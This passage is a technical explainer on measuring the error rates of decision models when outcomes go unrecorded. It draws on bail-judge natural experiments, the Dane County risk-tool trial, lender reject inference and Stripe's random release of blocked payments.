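*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a test at Netflix, whose homepage consists of rows of titles. The company wanted to estimate from its logs how much viewing it would lose without a given row. It compared self-normalized weighted estimates with the losses measured in 11 live experiments that removed rows. The R², a measure of how closely the estimates follow the live results, was 0.82. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the estimates are unbiased. If the R² is a squared correlation, as it often is, doubling every estimate would not change it. Netflix also tried several estimators before settling on this one, so if it used the same 11 experiments to choose, the R² somewhat overstates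 the estimator's accuracy.

### Which estimator wins, and when

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, used a ZOZOTOWN sample of about 10,000 records to estimate the click rate under Thompson sampling. The true rate was 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, excluded it. The intervals from weighting and from the doubly robust estimator included the true rate but were about 20 times wider. At roughly 0.8 percentage points, they were wider than the click rate itself and too wide to be of much use to the company.

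Another of their tests is closer to the insurer's problem because it estimates a classifier's accuracy. The data describe 15,000 patches of forest, each with one of seven kinds of tree cover. The researchers hid the true labels and logged only a random guess for each patch and whether it was right. The classifier was right 72.9% of the time according to the full labels. The direct method gave a narrow interval of 67.9% to 68.8%, while the other estimators gave much wider intervals that contained the true accuracy. In simulated data, the direct method's error did not shrink as the number of records grew from 500 to 50,000.

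*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger comparison, which tested six estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as offering a discount to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Where the exact answer was known, the median error was 2.9% for the direct method, 3.0% for the doubly robust estimator and 5.7% for weighting.

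The direct method can give the estimate closest to the truth and still give a misleading interval, because the interval reflects random variation but not the model's bias. In the ZOZOTOWN test, its whole interval lay within about 0.05 points of the true rate, so its estimate may well have been the closest. Li also finds that the direct method's nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 89% of the time.

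Which estimator is most accurate depends on what the analyst knows. In Li's tests, weighting with the true probabilities missed by more than 10% in 6.3% of settings. With estimated probabilities, it missed by that much in 37% to 63% of settings, depending on the estimation method, while the doubly robust estimator's typical error hardly changed. The direct method is instead sensitive to the outcome model. On one simulated dataset, a cruder model raised its error from 3.6% to 9.9%, making it worse than weighting, while the doubly robust estimator's error rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Li therefore recommends the doubly robust estimator when the analyst is unsure of the outcome model.

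None of the estimators corrects for the bias from testing a rule on the outcomes used to train it. When a rule was tested this way on two of Li's datasets, the doubly robust estimator overstated its value by 6.9% and 23.6%. Cross-fitting the outcome model, which usually guards against overfitting, made this bias worse because the rule itself already fit chance patterns in the data. Training the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings, but this split measures how well the training procedure works rather than the value of the particular rule a company already has.

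Benchmarks can also mislead if the "true" answer is itself an estimate. For three datasets from randomized trials, Li had to estimate the correct value by weighting. The direct method was the most accurate on all three when this estimate used data from different people than the estimates under test, but on none of them when it used data from the same people.

### Conditions that the researchers built in

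In the five scenarios of Corbin and colleagues, the weights use the same probabilities that the researchers used to hide the outcomes. Their success confirms that the formula works and that 10,000 cases are enough, but not that a hospital could estimate these probabilities from its own records. Li's results show how much harm a poor estimate can do, though Li notes that the selection rule in those tests was unusually hard to estimate. Having to estimate the probabilities is less of a concern with the withheld alerts, because a hospital that ran the lottery would know the 5% just as the researchers did.

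The blood-test results are real, but they have a different limitation. They come only from tests that doctors had ordered, so the "actual" AUROC describes patients whose doctors wanted the test. That is the right group for evaluating an alert that appears when a doctor places an order, but not for judging how the models would do on all patients or whether they could recommend extra tests. If doctors learned from the alerts to stop ordering predictable tests, the patients who would have had those tests would never enter the lottery, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

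Most of these studies also guarantee overlap. Li gave every action at least a 2% chance, Ulichney and Coston gave every outcome at least a 5% chance of being observed in their hospital simulations, and both ZOZOTOWN policies could recommend any item. Good results under these conditions don't show how well the methods work when a fixed threshold determines which outcomes are recorded. The deterministic ranking simulations by Tanaka and colleagues are an exception, but their method depends on the randomness of users' clicks.

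Ulichney and Coston also applied their methods to real laboratory results. For a blood marker of strain on the heart, the method that corrected only for selection gave a much lower estimate of the model's error than the combined estimator at two of the three hospitals. Nobody can tell from these data which estimate is closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no results.

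## Natural experiments with decision makers of differing strictness

One doctor might test a patient whom another would leave untested. If chance determines which doctor sees which patient, the records of the doctor who orders more tests include results for some of the kinds of patients the other leaves untested. Most research on this idea concerns bail. Large American courts give a case to whichever judge is on duty, and judges differ widely in how many defendants they release. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes that would be missing if a strict judge had decided the same cases.

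### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that compares an algorithm with human decision makers without guessing any missing outcomes. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record. The algorithm then "detains" more of them, riskiest first, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the analyst compares the two failure rates. *The Selective Labels Problem* tests the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

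Suppose a court randomly sends 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks the 900 defendants released by the lenient judge by predicted risk and picks the 100 riskiest to detain, of whom 50 had failed to appear.

| | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate among released |
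|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 144 | 18% |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 800 | 130 | 16.3% |

Every number in the last row comes from recorded outcomes, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Random assignment makes the two groups of 1,000 alike on average, so the comparison with the strict judge is fair even if both judges notice things that aren't in the record.

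But the last row describes the lenient judge and the algorithm together. If the algorithm decided alone, it might release some of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. Suppose it would release 30 of them, along with 770 of the 900 people the judge released, and that 120 of those 770 failed to appear. The algorithm would then have between 120 and 150 failures, depending on how many of the 30 would fail to appear. Contraction gives the algorithm's own failure rate exactly only if the algorithm would also have detained everyone the lenient judge did.

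The true error rate also includes people whom the algorithm would wrongly detain. Among the 900 people the lenient judge released, the algorithm acting alone would release 120 who failed to appear and detain 70 who did appear, for 190 errors. It could be right or wrong about each of the 100 people the judge detained, so its true error rate is between 19% and 29%. If it makes 165 errors among the 800 people the strict judge released, the range from that judge's records alone would be 16.5% to 36.5%. As with the insurer's worst-case bounds, each range is as wide as the share of cases with no recorded outcome.

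Contraction works best when the most lenient judge has decided many cases, and it cannot evaluate a release rate above that judge's own. In *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data*, Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis (2020) propose a causal modelling approach to the same evaluation problem.

### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which uses data on 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. The researchers set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check, trained an algorithm on the released defendants in 80% of the remaining cases, and evaluated it on the other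 20%.

To compare judges who saw similar defendants, they grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. They then divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest released 22.3 percentage points fewer. Contraction from the most lenient fifth gave these results:

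| | Extra detention by judges | Fall in failures to appear | Fall if the algorithm chose the same number | Extra detention the algorithm needed for the judges' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

Stricter judges did worse than the algorithm because they detained people from across the range of predicted risk. Judges in the second fifth could have made all their extra detentions among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

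The study's most quoted figures come from a different exercise, in which the algorithm replaces the judges entirely. It would reduce failures to appear by 24.7% at the judges' release rate, or it could keep failures constant and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%. The algorithm releases some people whom judges had detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They illustrate the risk of doing this with a hypothetical gang tattoo that judges can see but the data don't record. If judges never release young people with the tattoo, the filled-in outcomes will make all detained young people look as safe as those without it.

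They therefore repeated the calculation under the harshest assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The estimated reduction in failures to appear fell to about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original estimate, and the estimated reduction in jailing fell to about 19%, which is 44.2% of the original. Both gains remain substantial because much of the improvement comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

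These results show that the algorithm ranks defendants better than the judges do, but they don't establish its true error rate. Even the most lenient fifth of judges detained 17.1% of defendants, so without further assumptions the records only narrow the error rate to a range about 17 percentage points wide.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

A judge who released every defendant would leave no outcomes missing, and random assignment would make that judge's cases representative of the whole court's. Few courts have such a judge, but an analyst can plot the algorithm's error rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extend the trend to 100%. In the two-judge example, the error rate is 20.6% among the people the strict judge released and 21.1% among those the lenient judge released. A straight line through these points reaches 21.6% at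 full release.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use this approach to estimate error rates by race. Let T be 1 if an algorithm recommends release, and let y be 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct once released, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. For each racial group, they need two quantities that the records do not directly supply:

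μ = P(y = 1), the share who would commit misconduct

ρ = P(T = 1 and y = 1), the share whom the algorithm would release and who would commit misconduct

Each judge's released defendants give one value for each quantity, and the analyst extrapolates both to a release rate of 100%. The algorithm's release rate P(T = 1) needs no extrapolation, because its recommendation is available for everyone. The error rates follow by arithmetic:

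Share of those who would commit misconduct whom the algorithm would release = ρ / μ

Share of those who would not commit misconduct whom it would release = (P(T = 1) − ρ) / (1 − μ)

The overall error rate is the share of the group wrongly released, ρ, plus the share wrongly detained, 1 − P(T = 1) − μ + ρ. The total is 1 − P(T = 1) − μ + 2ρ.

Using 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, Arnold and colleagues estimate that μ, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, is 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants. They estimate that ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release, is 0.226 for white defendants and 0.213 for Black defendants. Among people who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would therefore release 65% of white defendants (0.226 / 0.346) and 49% of Black defendants (0.213 / 0.436). Averaged over people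 who would and would not commit misconduct, its release rate would be 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants.

The overall error rates are much closer. The algorithm recommended release for 73% of all defendants, and its release rates for the two groups differed by 10.4 percentage points. If the groups are about equal in size, it recommended release for roughly 78% of white and 68% of Black defendants, and the formula gives error rates of about 32% and 31%. An organisation that compared only overall error rates would miss the difference in treatment.

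When the researchers calculated the 7.9-point disparity from released defendants alone, it was only 1.2 points lower. Selective labels thus caused little bias in this measure, but they may have biased the underlying rates more, because similar biases in both groups would partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The same economists first developed the method for judges' own decisions. Their paper *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) attributes two-thirds of New York's gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same risk.

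### Judges who override an algorithm

In many courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

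The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people than the algorithm recommends isn't necessarily worse at prediction. For example, they compared a judge who releases 85% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Some people in this low-risk group had been jailed, so the researchers estimated the group's misconduct rate by extrapolating across judges to full release. They repeated this at a series of score cut-offs.

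On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. After allowing for chance variation in individual judges' results, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points). They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14.1 points). The differences between judges seem to reflect more than luck, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

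These results depend on some extrapolation, because with no assumption about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and used worst-case bounds for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% did worse. At low risk scores, some judges released everyone, so few defendants needed worst-case bounds.

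The comparison with random release is less reliable because it depends on the misconduct rate for all defendants. The straight-line estimate of that rate is 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% observed among released defendants. Since judges released 83%, this implies that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. A more flexible curve gives an overall rate of 13.5%, which implies only about 2%. It is hard to believe that judges detain such a safe group, even if they detain the wrong people. The trend line could be too low at full release.

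### Judges as an instrumental variable

Economists call the assignment of judges an instrumental variable, or instrument, because it affects whether an outcome is observed but is otherwise unrelated to that outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) use this framework in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* to work out what can be learned from the records of several decision makers.

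Natural experiments of this kind require that decision makers differ in how often they reveal outcomes. Among cases with the same recorded information, assignment to a decision maker must be unrelated to unrecorded information. The decision maker must also affect the recorded outcome only by determining whether anyone observes it. These conditions alone give bounds on the error rate. The analyst calculates a worst-case range from each decision maker's cases, then keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the two-judge example, the ranges for the algorithm's error rate are 19% to 29% and 16.5% to 36.5%, so the combined range is 19% to 29%.

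The strict judge adds nothing here, but can help when the analyst calculates bounds separately for each kind of case. Suppose one judge releases 95% of drug defendants and 75% of theft defendants, while another releases 75% of drug defendants and 95% of theft defendants. Their combined records bound the error rate to a range at most 5 percentage points wide for each type of offence, even though neither judge is especially lenient overall.

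An exact error rate needs a further assumption. With two judges, the formula in Chen and colleagues divides the difference in known errors by the difference in release rates:

(0.190 − 0.165) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 25%

The formula treats the additional cases the lenient judge reveals as representative of all cases. The straight-line extrapolation gave 21.6% from the same records. The two figures differ because the formula implies 60 errors among the 100 people the lenient judge detained and the straight line implies 26, and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

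The formula is valid if all judges use unrecorded information in the same way and differ only in how much each adds to the probability of release. It may fail if a lenient judge gives the benefit of the doubt only to borderline defendants, who are not typical of all defendants. Chen and colleagues consider the formula's assumption too strong for many real settings. Bounds based on instruments also fit into Rambachan and colleagues' framework, which limits how much unobserved cases can differ from observed ones.

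Chen and colleagues then used their results to train models. They took 10,459 home loans with known repayment, simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of loans the officers refused. Weighting by recorded features was about as accurate as training on the visible loans without correction. A model trained to minimise the worst-case error did better, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on unrecorded information. It outperformed a model based on the exact formula even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because dividing by a small difference between officers makes the estimates unstable.

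### Where the assumptions can fail

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to examine. In both New York and the mid-Atlantic city, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency among cases from similar times and places. Unrecorded characteristics could still be related to leniency, but a duty schedule gives little opportunity to match particular defendants to particular judges. An insurer that sends its hardest claims to its most experienced reviewers would violate this assumption.

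Other effects of the judge on the outcome are harder to rule out. Judges also set bail amounts and conditions of release, which may change how defendants behave. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail does not affect misconduct, but they also find that the most successful judges more often require drug treatment or counselling. If those conditions prevent some misconduct, part of these judges' apparent skill at prediction is skill at choosing conditions.

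Many older studies of this kind assume that judges rank cases alike, so that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus others. If judges ranked defendants by the same reasonably accurate measure of risk, misconduct rates among released defendants would be higher for judges who released more people. Angelova and colleagues found no such relationship in the mid-Atlantic city, which contradicts the assumption. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* models one reason for such disagreement, which is that judges may observe and interpret information differently.

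Contraction and extrapolation can both tolerate such disagreement but can still mislead if leniency is correlated with skill. In the two-judge example, the lenient judge might be unusually good at spotting people who will not appear in court. That judge and the algorithm together could then outperform the strict judge even if the algorithm contributed little. In extrapolation, if the most lenient judges make the best use of private information, misconduct among the people they release will be low for their release rate, and the trend line will end too low.

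Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges had special skill in choosing whom to release by training a model only on people those judges had released. If they had such skill, the model would have predicted too few failures among similar people released by stricter judges, but its predictions were about right for every group. They also looked at judges whose release rates varied between courthouses and periods, and again found no sign that more lenient decisions relied on better private information. These tests compare people whom judges released, so they provide little evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

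The closer the most lenient judge comes to releasing every defendant, the less a wrong trend line can distort the estimated error rate. If that judge releases 98% of defendants, the other 2% can move the error rate by at most 2 percentage points. If that judge releases only 60%, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the trend line.

### What an AI deployment offers instead

Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could work for police officers, benefits examiners and medical providers, provided that cases are assigned nearly at random and some outcomes are recorded. An AI model with a single decision rule is more like a court with only one judge. An insurer may run its model on many servers, but a claim gets the same decision on all of them, so there is no stricter or more lenient decision maker whose cases could supply the outcomes that the model's rule leaves unrecorded.

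Variation among human reviewers can help only if it affects which accepted claims are checked. If the insurer's reviewers see only escalated claims, differences between them can't be used to estimate errors among the 80,000 accepted ones, even if the rota assigns work at random. The reviewers would also need discretion to open accepted claims. A reviewer who opens many files would then be the equivalent of a lenient judge.

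Estimating the overall error rate from reviewers of differing strictness may require extrapolating far beyond the share of files that any of them opened. Suppose two reviewers each receive a random 10,000 accepted claims, of which 100 are wrong. One opens 500 files and finds 25 errors (5%), while the other opens 3,000 and finds 75 (2.5%). A straight line through these points predicts an error rate of −4.5% if a reviewer opened every file. The true rate is 1%. Using the second reviewer's records alone, the rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if none of the unopened files are wrong, to 70.75%, if all of them are. Bail decisions suit this method unusually well because judges typically release most defendants, whereas reviewers seldom open most of the files that a system has accepted.

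The choice of reviewer can also affect the recorded outcome directly, a problem that bail largely avoids. A court records a missed appearance the same way whichever judge released the defendant, but a claims reviewer decides what the right answer was, and one who opens many files may spend less time on each and miss errors. The AI's own answer may influence the reviewer too. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, has studied how such recommendations affect judges. An insurer could reduce this influence by asking reviewers to record their decision before they see the system's.

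Regional offices with different escalation thresholds still rank claims the same way, because the same model scores every claim. Suppose the northern office escalates the 20% of claims on which the model is least confident, and the southern office escalates the least confident 60%. If the regions receive similar claims, southern reviewers find errors of a kind that northern reviewers never see. But the claims may differ, because people choose where they live and the north may have more storm damage or older houses. Comparing periods with different thresholds has the same problem, since claims may differ by season. Neither office reviews the 40% of claims on which the model is most confident, so neither learns how often the model is wrong about them.

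An insurer that uses two different AI models can do better by randomly sending each claim to one model for a decision, with equal probability, while recording what both would have done. Suppose the second model would escalate 8,000 of the 80,000 claims that the first would accept. Each of those 8,000 has a 50% chance of review, so the insurer can count each first-model error found in review twice to estimate the total among them. Because the chance of review is random and known, the insurer needs no trend line or assumption about reviewers' skill. The other 72,000 claims, which both models would accept, still have no chance of review.

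## Randomized trials and deliberate random acceptance

An insurer can randomly choose which of two models decides each claim. In a court, the law may require a person to decide every case, but whether that person sees an algorithm's advice can still be randomized. Lenders and payment companies can also override some of their systems' refusals at random.

### Advice in a random half of cases

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a trial can establish when a judge decides some cases with an AI system's recommendation and others without it. A decision counts as wrong if the judge releases someone who then fails to appear in court, or imposes cash bail on someone who would have appeared without it. The second kind of error goes unrecorded because nobody learns whether a defendant given cash bail would have appeared without it.

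Suppose 1,000 cases fall into each arm of the trial:

| | Released without bail | Failed to appear | Appeared | Bail imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 700 | 140 | 560 | 300 |
| With advice | 720 | 130 | 590 | 280 |

Let N be the number of defendants in an arm who would appear if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. The judge imposes unnecessary bail on N − 560 people without advice and N − 590 with it, so the total errors are

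Without advice: 140 + (N − 560) = N − 420

With advice: 130 + (N − 590) = N − 460

Advice therefore prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever N is. But the trial does not identify the error rate either with or without advice. The records show only that N is between 590 and 860, so the error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 44% without advice and from 13% to 40% with it.

D'Amour, whose article is a commentary on this work, shows that the difference depends on just two figures that organisations already track, the number of people accepted and the number of failures among them:

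Change in errors = 2 × change in failures − change in releases

In the example, this is 2 × (−10) − 20 = −40. If an unnecessary bail order is only ℓ times as bad as a missed failure to appear, the 2 becomes 1 + ℓ and the change in releases is multiplied by ℓ.

The calculation works only if N is the same in both arms, so the advice must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the single-blind assumption. It would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and this changed the defendant's behaviour. The advice in one case must also not affect other cases. A judge who learns from the tool and applies that knowledge to cases without advice would make the two arms look more alike than they should.

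### Bounding the error of the AI alone

No arm of the trial lets the AI decide, but researchers can compute its recommendation for every case. The trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. When the judge had no advice, the decisions compared with the tool's recommendations as follows:

| | Tool advised release | Tool advised cash bail |
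|---|---|---|
| Judge released without bail | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

The outcomes in the top row are on record. In the bottom right cell, the judge and the tool made the same choice, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. The only missing outcomes that affect it are in the 9.4% of cases where the judge imposed bail and the tool advised release. The judge was right in all of these cases if every defendant would have misbehaved, and the tool was right in all of them if none would have.

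Each of these cases can therefore add one error to the tool's side of the comparison or one to the judge's. With equal costs for the two kinds of error, the range for the difference is 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 percentage points wide. D'Amour gives the general width for one arm as

(1 + ℓ) × P(human refuses, AI would accept)

If unnecessary bail is half as costly as a missed failure, the width is 1.5 × 9.4 = 14.1 points.

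The range for the tool's own error rate is wider still, at 9.4 + 15.8 = 25.2 points. Both cells in the bottom row now count, because there is no judge's error to cancel the tool's. A trial of advice thus gives more information about whether the tool beats the judge than about how often the tool is wrong.

Using both arms can narrow the range for the difference. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 cases, and the tool would release 650 defendants in each. Without advice, the judge releases 550 of those 650, of whom 510 appear and 40 fail to. With advice, the judge releases 570 of the 650, of whom 490 appear and 80 fail to. Since the arms are alike, at least 510 of the 650 would appear if released and at least 80 would not, which leaves 60 uncertain. The range for the difference is then 12 points wide, compared with 20 using only the arm without advice and 16 using only the arm with it.

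The analyst can safely combine the people who appeared in one arm with the people who failed to appear in the other, because these are certainly different people. Adding up everyone released in either arm may count the same kinds of people twice, and D'Amour explains that nobody can check this by rerunning a human decision, as one can with software. D'Amour notes that taking one group from each arm gives tighter bounds than comparing with the most lenient decision maker alone, as contraction does.

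### What the Dane County trial found

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool uses age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a random half of first hearings, the court commissioner deciding bail and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and the recommendation.

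Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the tool's advice. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the advice and 58% when they did not. But 28% of all defendants in the advice group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime, a difference that chance could easily explain. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

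They are not certain of the reason, but their best guesses are that the tool separated high and low risks poorly and that bail itself hardly deterred misconduct. They estimate that a bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its advice and in 75.5% after seeing it. The share released without bail hardly changed (74.8% and 74.4%), so by D'Amour's formula any sizeable change in the error rate had to come from a change in misconduct among those released. The researchers found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime.

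The tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher, even at the end of the range most favourable to it. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed case of misconduct. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. The tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

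They also gave the same information about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about much stronger current models, but anyone with the records could run a newer model on the same cases and calculate its bounds without another trial.

The single-blind assumption may not hold here. The tool's recommendations covered supervision after release as well as bail, but the analysis leaves out supervision. If the recommendations led to closer supervision, and supervision changed how released defendants behaved, N would differ between the arms. The lawyers could also have told their clients about the scores. The similar rates of misconduct in the two groups suggest that any such effect was small, though effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

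The county decided to end the random comparison before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 all eligible defendants in custody would have an assessment at their first hearing, which would leave no group without advice.

### Lenders that accepted people they would have refused

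A lender that approves some applicants it would normally refuse can observe outcomes it would otherwise have to guess through reject inference. Such data are rare. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) reports that one credit supplier occasionally accepted almost every applicant, and absorbed the cost, to get records that needed no correction. The supplier would usually have turned away about a third of these applicants, and it recorded which ones.

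Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used these records to check how much a scoring model's measured accuracy depends on who is in the test. An account counted as bad if it went to debt recovery within 12 months.

| Model trained on | Correct when tested on usual accepts | Correct when tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
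| Usual accepts | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Usual accepts, reweighted | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| All applicants | | 72.2% |

A lender that tested the first model only on the applicants it normally accepts would have reported an error rate of 23.8%, but the rate for all applicants was 29.2%. Reweighting the training data changed the model little and did not correct the bias from testing on accepted applicants. The reweighted model had a slightly worse AUROC (0.777) than the plain model (0.782).

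The supplier usually applied a fixed cut-off without exceptions. Rejected applicants therefore had no chance of acceptance, so overlap failed, and accepted applicants were certain to be accepted, so their correct weight was 1. Banasik and Crook point out the paradox that weighting can then change the results only when the analyst's model of the rule is imperfect.

Knowing the outcomes of all the refused applicants would hardly have improved the model's ranking, since training on everyone gave an AUROC of only 0.784. Banasik and Crook suggest that the supplier's usual standards were loose enough that its records already contained many bad accounts. Nearly 30% of the applicants it normally accepted turned out bad. A lender with a default rate of 2% might learn much more from the applicants it refuses.

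*Fighting Sampling Bias* reports a newer case, in which Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. According to an earlier paper on the same sample, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, these customers received loans without being scored. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the usual way.

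The researchers trained scoring models on accepted applicants, estimated the models' performance by several methods, and compared each estimate with performance on the random loans. The table gives the typical error of the estimates. The last column gives the error in estimating the share of bad loans a lender would have if it accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Method | Error in AUROC | Error in share of bad loans |
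|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | | 11.7 points |
| Simulated outcomes for refused applicants | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The method in the last row draws an outcome for each refused applicant at random, using the default probability from an existing score. It repeats this many times and averages the results. It did well because the existing scores were evidently not far wrong about refused applicants. The lender could not have learned this from its ordinary loan records, and another lender's scores may be much worse. The doubly robust estimator did badly partly because the researchers had to adapt it to data with no outcomes for refused applicants, and partly because it had to predict outcomes from more than 2,400 features.

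The data contain 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications. If 39% of the accepted loans were bad, the overall share of bad loans could not exceed 58% even if every refused applicant had defaulted, yet it was 66% in the random sample. The random borrowers must therefore differ from these applicants. The paper also mentions a historical acceptance rate of 20–40%, so the data may include only some of the refusals. If so, part of the error attributed to selection in the table may come from comparing different populations.

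Reject inference also improved training less than evaluation. Only four of nine methods for correcting the training data ranked ahead of ignoring the refused applicants. The best method, which the researchers designed, raised the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.817. Both lenders' data suggest that random acceptance is mainly useful for getting an unbiased measurement of the model, though it may also improve the model.

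### Releasing payments that a model has blocked

Payment companies face the same problem as lenders. If a model blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* is a first-hand account of how the payment company Stripe dealt with this. In his example, the company trains a fraud model, then trains another a year later with the same method and features. The new model looks much worse. The main reason is that the old model has been blocking payments, which distorts the new model's data, though fraudsters may also have adapted.

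The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates it with invented figures for a million payments:

| | Payments | Outcome known | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model allows | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Model blocks | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Each released payment represents 20. The model therefore caught about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and blocked about 20,000 legitimate payments. Adding the 10,000 frauds it missed gives 30,000 errors and a true error rate of 3.0%. The variance formula for weighted estimates gives a standard error of only 0.06 percentage points. To get this estimate, the company let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

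To reduce that cost, Stripe made the chance of release depend on the model's score. It released a larger share of payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model was unsure, and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Manapat describes this as spending a limited budget, such as $10,000 a month of deliberately allowed fraud, where the company will learn the most.

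When the company first tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates fluctuated sharply because individual payments with very large weights entered and left the window.

A fraudster whose card is declined will often try again. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The attempts are also far from independent, so the usual error bars are too narrow. Manapat solves both problems by making one random draw for a whole payment session and then allowing or blocking every attempt in it.

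### Choosing the probabilities in advance

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* treats the choice of probabilities as a problem in its own right. The paper considers a system such as a music service, which picks one item to recommend and records whether the user plays it. If the company knows neither which policy it will later want to evaluate nor which items users like, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. If it knows both, the best probability for each item is proportional to

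(target policy's probability of choosing the item) × √(chance that the user plays it)

This favours popular items, because plays contribute most of the variance in a weighted estimate. The resulting estimate is more accurate than one from running the target policy itself, and users play more items while the data are being collected.

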